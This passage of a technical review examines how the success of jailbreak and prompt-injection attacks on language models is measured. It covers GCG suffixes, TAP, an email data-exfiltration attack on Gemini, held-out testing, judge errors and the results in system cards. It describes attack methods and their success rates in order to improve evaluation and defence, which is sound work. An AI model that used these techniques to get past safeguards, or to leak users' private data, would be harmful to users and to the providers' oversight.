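Even a correct bound of this kind would not apply directly to most of the attacks discussed so far. The theorem treats $T$ as a fixed fact that the attacker wants to infer, which reasonably describes extracting a system prompt. In a jailbreak or a prompt injection, the attacker wants an input that works and doesn't have to infer anything. If their first trigger works 99.9% of the time, one query is enough for a failure rate of 0.1%, however little the output reveals. Conversely, learning with certainty that one trigger fails may bring them hardly any closer to finding one that succeeds.

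If each random attempt, as in Best-of-N, succeeds with probability $p$, reducing the chance that all of them fail to $\varepsilon$ takes $\ln \varepsilon / \ln(1-p)$ attempts, or 688 for $p = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. This number also grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, even though the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that an attacker with almost no information needs around $1/\varepsilon$ queries and that even a small leak reduces this to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. But this attacker uses only whether an attempt has succeeded and already gets the logarithm, so the sharp transition that the paper describes has no basis in this case.

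### Hiding logits and reasoning

The measurements still suggest that showing logits or reasoning makes attacks easier. Reasoning appears to be at least as useful to attackers as logits, possibly because it, like some refusals, shows what led the model to treat an input as suspicious. A provider that hides log-probabilities but displays the full reasoning may therefore not gain much protection.

Hiding both outputs makes an attack take more queries but doesn't prevent it. A thousand queries is fewer than the 2,700 that TAP used on Gemini 2.0. Attackers can also get information by asking the target model to compare two prompts, which Kaneko and Baldwin did not test. Hiding a separate record of a model's reasoning is not enough if the model will explain its thinking in an ordinary answer, as GPT-4o mini did in this experiment.

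Providers should not follow MBZUAI's suggestion to use the formula to set query limits. In the 80% signal example, a limit of 35 queries would appear safe, although 21 are enough for the attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin also recommend keeping leakage below one bit per query, but this rules out almost nothing for jailbreaks, because the success or failure of an attempt never has more than one bit of uncertainty.

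The query counts come from models released in 2024 and 2025 and can't be carried over to models that resist these attacks much better. When every attempt fails, as in the first attacks by Yin and colleagues on GPT-5.6, the outcome is certain, so the mutual information is zero whatever the provider reveals. By this measure, logits would be useless to the attacker, even though a graded score may be most useful when every attempt fails.

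## How attack success is checked on data the attacker did not optimise on

An optimised trigger usually works less often on new examples than on the training examples, because the search selected it for its success on the training examples. Evaluators therefore measure the attack success rate on a held-out set that the search never uses. What they need to hold out depends on what a real attacker would not know in advance, and what was held out differed between the studies described so far.

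### Why training success overstates an attack

Luck affects a trigger's measured success in two ways. The target model may happen to comply in the sampled outputs, and the training examples may happen to suit the trigger. Suppose the trigger succeeds on example $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the attacker picks $n$ examples at random from a large population and draws one output for each, the variance of the measured success rate is

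$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\operatorname{Var}[p_i] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\Big)$$

The first term comes from the choice of examples and the second from sampling. If the trigger succeeds 90% of the time on half of all examples and 10% of the time on the other half, the terms are 0.16 and 0.09. With 25 examples, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around the true rate of 50%. A search that compares many triggers and keeps those with the highest scores favours triggers whose scores are inflated by both kinds of error.

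Computing the cross-entropy loss from exact probabilities removes sampling error on each example, but the attacker still optimises on only a sample of possible conversations. A trigger can make the target string likely in the 25 conversations used for optimisation and unlikely in a new one. Gray-box attacks therefore need held-out data just as much as black-box attacks do.

Shi and colleagues measure the finished trigger by the judge's 0-1 verdict on unseen data, whatever loss guided the search. Success counts can be compared across attacks, whereas TAP's edit distances and Beam Search's log-probabilities are on different scales. A lower loss also doesn't always mean more successes. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tried to make Llama 2 write exact harmful strings. Two methods ended with average losses of 5.0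 and 4.5 and produced none of the strings. A third reached 0.9 but produced only 3% of them, while GCG, which the paper introduced, reached 0.3 and produced 57%.

### Triggers for one case and triggers for many

In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the whole input, so a trigger that works on a single request is enough. A fair test can reuse that request if it samples new outputs. In the email attack, the attacker does not know what the user and the assistant have discussed, so a fair test needs conversations that were not used in the search. A trigger that must work across cases can succeed much less often than one optimised for a single case. AutoInject succeeded on 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash with a suffix optimised for each case, but its best reusable suffix worked on only 7%.

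Zou and colleagues provided the early model for testing universal triggers on language models. They optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests, then added the same suffix to 100 requests that the search had not used. They did the same with AutoPrompt, the older gradient-based method that GCG extends:

| Attack | Target model | 25 training requests | 100 held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna 7B | 100% | 98% |
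| AutoPrompt | Vicuna 7B | 96% | 98% |
| GCG | Llama 2 7B Chat | 88% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt | Llama 2 7B Chat | 36% | 35% |

The suffixes did almost as well on the new requests. Each training request counts for four points, so the gap for GCG on Llama 2 equals one training request. The new requests came from the same benchmark and covered the same themes, so the test shows that the suffixes worked on new requests similar to the training ones.

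Nobody could have counted on this result in advance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and some might work on 25 requests by coincidence. The standard worst-case bound (Hoeffding's inequality applied to every candidate at once) gives the number of training examples that would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no suffix does more than 10 points better in training than it really is:

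$$n \geq \frac{\ln(32{,}000^{20}) + \ln 20}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 10{,}500$$

With 25 examples the bound guarantees nothing, and only the held-out test could show that the suffix was general.

A universal trigger can succeed more often than triggers optimised for single cases, even though it has to work on many. When Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests against Llama 2, while a single universal suffix succeeded on 84% of requests that had not been used to optimise it. The sets of requests differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Optimising for many requests may steer the search away from suffixes that make one opening phrase likely without otherwise making the model more compliant. The researchers also found that it helped to start with one request and add another only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

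Other attacks generalise much worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, studied white-box attacks on models that answer questions about images. The attacker alters an image so that the model gives a fixed reply to one question, then pairs the same image with other questions. The results for one target, InternVL-2.5, were:

| Attack | Question used in the search | Similar questions | Questions unrelated to the image |
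|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| MIM | 96.4% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| VMA | 94.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |

All four attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time on the original question, so that result did not show which would work on other questions. The first three optimise for the target reply to one question. The fourth, the researchers' own, adds a loss term that makes the reply depend more on the image and less on the question's wording.

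### What Google DeepMind held out

Google DeepMind's protocol for the email attack starts by fixing a scenario, which consists of the type of private data, the format of the retrieved text and the function that the attacker exploits. For each scenario, Shi and colleagues made 2,000 prompts and split them into training, validation and test sets. The test set had 500 examples. Some parts of the prompt varied within a scenario and others did not:

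| Part of the prompt | Within one scenario |
|---|---|
| System instructions and available functions | The same |
| The user's request, such as to summarise the last email | The same |
| Type of private data | The same |
| Earlier conversation, up to ten turns | Different in every prompt |
| The private value, such as a passport number | Different in every prompt |
| The attacker's email address | Varied |

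A high success rate on the test set therefore shows that a trigger works in new conversations and on new private values, but not that it would work if the user asked for something else or the developer changed the system instructions. The ideal trigger in the same paper's threat model has to work across different user requests, which this dataset largely does not test. The results of Wang and colleagues are a reason not to assume that a trigger will do so, although they concern images, and the weaker attacks there had been optimised on a single question.

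The conversations in all three sets were also synthetic and made in the same way, so real conversations may differ from them in ways that a random split can't reveal. Every prompt already contained the attacker's email, so the success rate leaves out cases in which the assistant would never have retrieved it.

Each step of the search tested triggers on a random batch of 25 to 50 training prompts. Shi and colleagues found this random selection important for getting triggers that worked on the validation and test sets. A long search that reuses the same 25 prompts can gradually fit the trigger to them. With new batches, a trigger that scored well by luck has to do well on different prompts to stay ahead. The drawback is noise. If a trigger works half the time, its score has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on a batch of 25 and about 7 on a batch of 50.

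Defences also need to be tested on held-out data. When Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks, it kept the conversations, private values and tools used in testing separate from those used in training. The published tests covered an email function, which was in the training data, and a calendar function, which was not. Against Gemini 2.5, TAP's best trigger succeeded on 53.6% of the email examples and 94.6% of the calendar examples, whereas on Gemini 2.0 it had worked almost every time in both scenarios. Testing only the email function would have made the training look more effective against TAP than it was.

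Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning write a new trigger for each case, so evaluators have to hold out cases from the attacker model's training. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on the GitHub tasks in AgentDyn and tested it on the whole benchmark, including GitHub. Breaking down their results against GPT-5.6 Terra by subject shows how much the training tasks contributed:

| Tasks | Used in training | Success with one trigger | At least one success in ten |
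|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Yes | 29.2% | 58.3% |
| Daily life | No | 17.9% | 45.0% |
| Shopping | No | 7.9% | 31.7% |

Across the two unseen subjects, the attack succeeded about 13% of the time with one trigger and between 38% and 39% with ten, compared with 18.3% and 45.0% on the whole benchmark. Some of the gap may be because the unseen subjects were harder, since shopping was also the hardest subject when the target was GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacker's training still carried over to unseen subjects, since the untrained model never succeeded.

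### Choosing the best of many triggers

Suppose a search tries 100 triggers that each succeed exactly half the time, and scores each one on its own random batch of 25 examples. The scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring trigger will appear to succeed about 75% of the time purely by luck. On new examples, it will succeed about half the time.

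A larger test set reduces the problem. With 500 examples and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Shi and colleagues chose the best trigger on the test set itself, by running all the triggers from an attack on the 500 test examples and reporting the highest success rate. Each attack had produced fewer than 20 triggers. If 20 triggers all had a true success rate of 50% and independent errors, the highest measured rate would average about 54%, which is 1.87 standard errors too high.

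The actual bias is probably smaller, partly because all the triggers ran on the same prompts. A test set with many easy prompts raises every score, so it does not help one trigger beat another. In the earlier example, half the prompts had a 90% chance of success and half had 10%. If the same prompts were easy or hard for every trigger, the scores would differ only through the sampling error of 1.3 points, and choosing the best of 20 triggers would add 2.5 points. The choice of prompts could still make all the scores too high or too low, without favouring either direction.

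The triggers are also unlikely to be equally good. If one is far better than the rest, it will be chosen whatever the errors are, and its score will be right on average. If two equally good triggers are far ahead of the rest, choosing the higher scorer adds about 1.3 points on average when their errors are independent. The bias also shrinks near 0% and 100%, where scores vary less. TAP's 99.8% on the email scenario is 499 successes out of 500, so luck can have added very little to it.

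An evaluator can avoid the bias by choosing the trigger on the validation set and running only that trigger on the test set. The errors that influenced the choice are then separate from those in the final measurement. This method may select the second-best trigger, but the reported rate will be correct on average for the trigger it selects.

Shi and colleagues note that their method matches a threat model in which the attacker submits only the best trigger. A real attacker would have to choose that trigger before seeing the victims' data, as an evaluator does with a validation set. For a defender, overestimating attack success by a few points is safer than underestimating it. This error matters more when comparing attacks with similar scores, because an attack that produces 20 triggers has more chances to score well by luck than one that produces five.

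The fine-tuning attack on Gemini had no held-out examples. Labunets and colleagues reported the best of 45 rounds for each example, with 20 outputs per round. If the true success rate on one example stayed at 50%, the measured rate in the best round would be about 74%. This inflation would be smaller on examples where the trigger nearly always worked or nearly always failed. The control with random numbers benefited from the same selection of the best round.

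Running each chosen trigger another 20 times would have removed this bias, though it would not have shown whether the trigger worked on other documents. The transfer tests came close to such a rerun. Triggers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had scored 82.0% in the main experiment, scored 87.5% and 88.0% on two closely related versions of the same model. These scores are reassuring if the researchers fixed each trigger before the new test. But if they again took the best round for each example, chance could have inflated the scores even more than in the main experiment, because each round had five outputs instead of 20.

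### Repeated sampling

Drawing several outputs per example makes the measured success rate more precise, but it cannot make up for having few examples. In the earlier case with 25 examples, drawing 20 outputs for each would reduce the standard deviation only from 10 points to 8.1. Using the same 500 queries on 500 different examples would reduce it to 2.2.

Some studies instead use repeated sampling to measure the chance of at least one success. Zou and colleagues set GPT and Claude models to give the same reply every time and checked one reply per request. For Google's PaLM 2, they checked eight replies and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being harmful, this rule gives a success rate of 57%. Their success rates of 66.0% for PaLM 2 and 46.9% for GPT-4 therefore don't show which model was more robust.

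Both of those figures also count a request as a success if any of several suffixes works. On GPT-3.5, that rule gave 86.6%, compared with 47.4% for the better single suffix. The rule is reasonable for a jailbreak, where the attacker can try one suffix after another, but less so for an attacker who sends one email to many strangers and may have only one attempt with each.

### Errors by the judge

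Held-out data does not protect against a faulty judge, because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on new examples. If $p$ is the true success rate, $s$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is on average

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If a judge recognises 95% of successful attacks and wrongly accepts 2% of failed ones, a true success rate of 50% is measured as 48.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 0.5% is measured as about 2.5%, five times too high. Small judge errors therefore matter most for well-defended models, where few attacks succeed.

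Early jailbreak studies often judged success crudely. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, counted a reply as a success if it contained none of about 30 phrases, most of them typical of refusals. An incoherent reply can pass that test. The list also includes "illegal", so a fully harmful answer that contains that word counts as a failure.

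A search that uses the judge's verdicts also tends to find triggers that exploit the judge's mistakes. The final test should therefore use a stricter judge, like the one Labunets and colleagues wrote, or have people read some of the replies.

The email attack is easier to judge because Google's judge only checks a function call. The judge ignores the subject line, but Gemini must actually make the call. If Gemini only writes the text of the call in its reply, no email is sent, and the judge counts the attack as a failure.

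### Static and adaptive test sets

A test with unseen conversations and a perfect judge can still give a misleading result if the triggers were optimised against an older model. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 on a static set of 1,799 prompts with triggers they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts covered all three types of private data and five tools that Google had left out of the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

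In adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5, TAP's best triggers succeeded far more than 18% of the time in both the email and the calendar scenarios. Shi and colleagues say that with the static test alone they would have overestimated the model's robustness. The unseen tools in that test made it harder for the defence, but the triggers were fixed, so the attacker could not adapt them in response to the training.

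The static comparison also favours the new model because of how the researchers obtained the triggers. Suppose 10% of candidate triggers work on each of two models, and the models' weaknesses are unrelated. If an evaluator collects only triggers that work on the first model, those triggers will succeed 100% of the time on the first and 10% on the second, although the two are equally robust. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect is smaller, but some of the drop from 92% to 18% could have occurred without any defence.

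Adaptation explains only part of the gap between the static and adaptive results. The static figure is an average over many triggers, while the adaptive figures are for the best trigger in each scenario, and the tools may also differ. Running the best Gemini 2.0 trigger on the same email test would give a cleaner comparison.

A static set of attacks is still useful as a quick check for regressions. If a new model does worse than the previous one on attacks that developers and attackers already know, something has probably gone wrong. An improvement is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to resist only those attacks.

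### How 2026 system cards report these tests

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat compared two cards from spring 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one result, for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The robustness score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. The static test did detect a decline, which looks much larger when expressed as a rise in attack success from 0.2% to 3.7%.

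Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of use and had an attacker that adapted its attacks. VentureBeat, the technology site The Decoder, in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported these figures from Anthropic's cards:

| Test | Attempts | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use, 129 environments, no safeguards | Rate per attempt | 50.7% (Sonnet 4.6) | 31.5% (Opus 4.8) |
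| Indirect injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) | 2.0% (Opus 5) |
| Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% (Opus 4.8) | 0.41% (Fable 5) |

With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, attack success in the browser test for Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5%. Results from different companies are therefore comparable only if they all measure the model alone or all measure the product with its safeguards. Google's published tests of Gemini measured the model without its outer safeguards.

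The number of attempts changes the meaning of a success rate just as much. If 0.41% is the share of all coding attempts that succeeded, and every scenario was equally vulnerable, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios. If the successes were concentrated in a few weak scenarios, the attacker would succeed in far fewer than 56%. Yin and colleagues' successes were uneven across tasks. Readers therefore need both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

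The Decoder reports that Opus 5 brought the browser result down to 0% across 129 scenarios. The usual 95% upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios is still 2.3%, assuming that new scenarios resemble the tested ones and the attacker is no stronger. If these are the same 129 environments that Anthropic used for Opus 4.8, they may gradually stop being held-out data for the defence, because a developer who sees where one model fails can correct those weaknesses in the next, even without training on the test directly.

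An attacker who makes 200 attempts at one scenario and is scored on that same scenario is optimising for a single case. The score is relevant to threats where the attacker can rehearse on a close copy of the victim's setup. It does not measure how well one hidden instruction would work on many users, which Google's split was designed to test. A system card should also state what the attacker saw after each attempt.

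Tests by outsiders can reach cases the developer did not think of. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports on external red teaming and on tests of coding, computer use and browser use. It describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Another of Anthropic's system cards includes a live bug bounty, in which attackers choose their own methods, so the developer can't tune the model to a fixed list of triggers beforehand.
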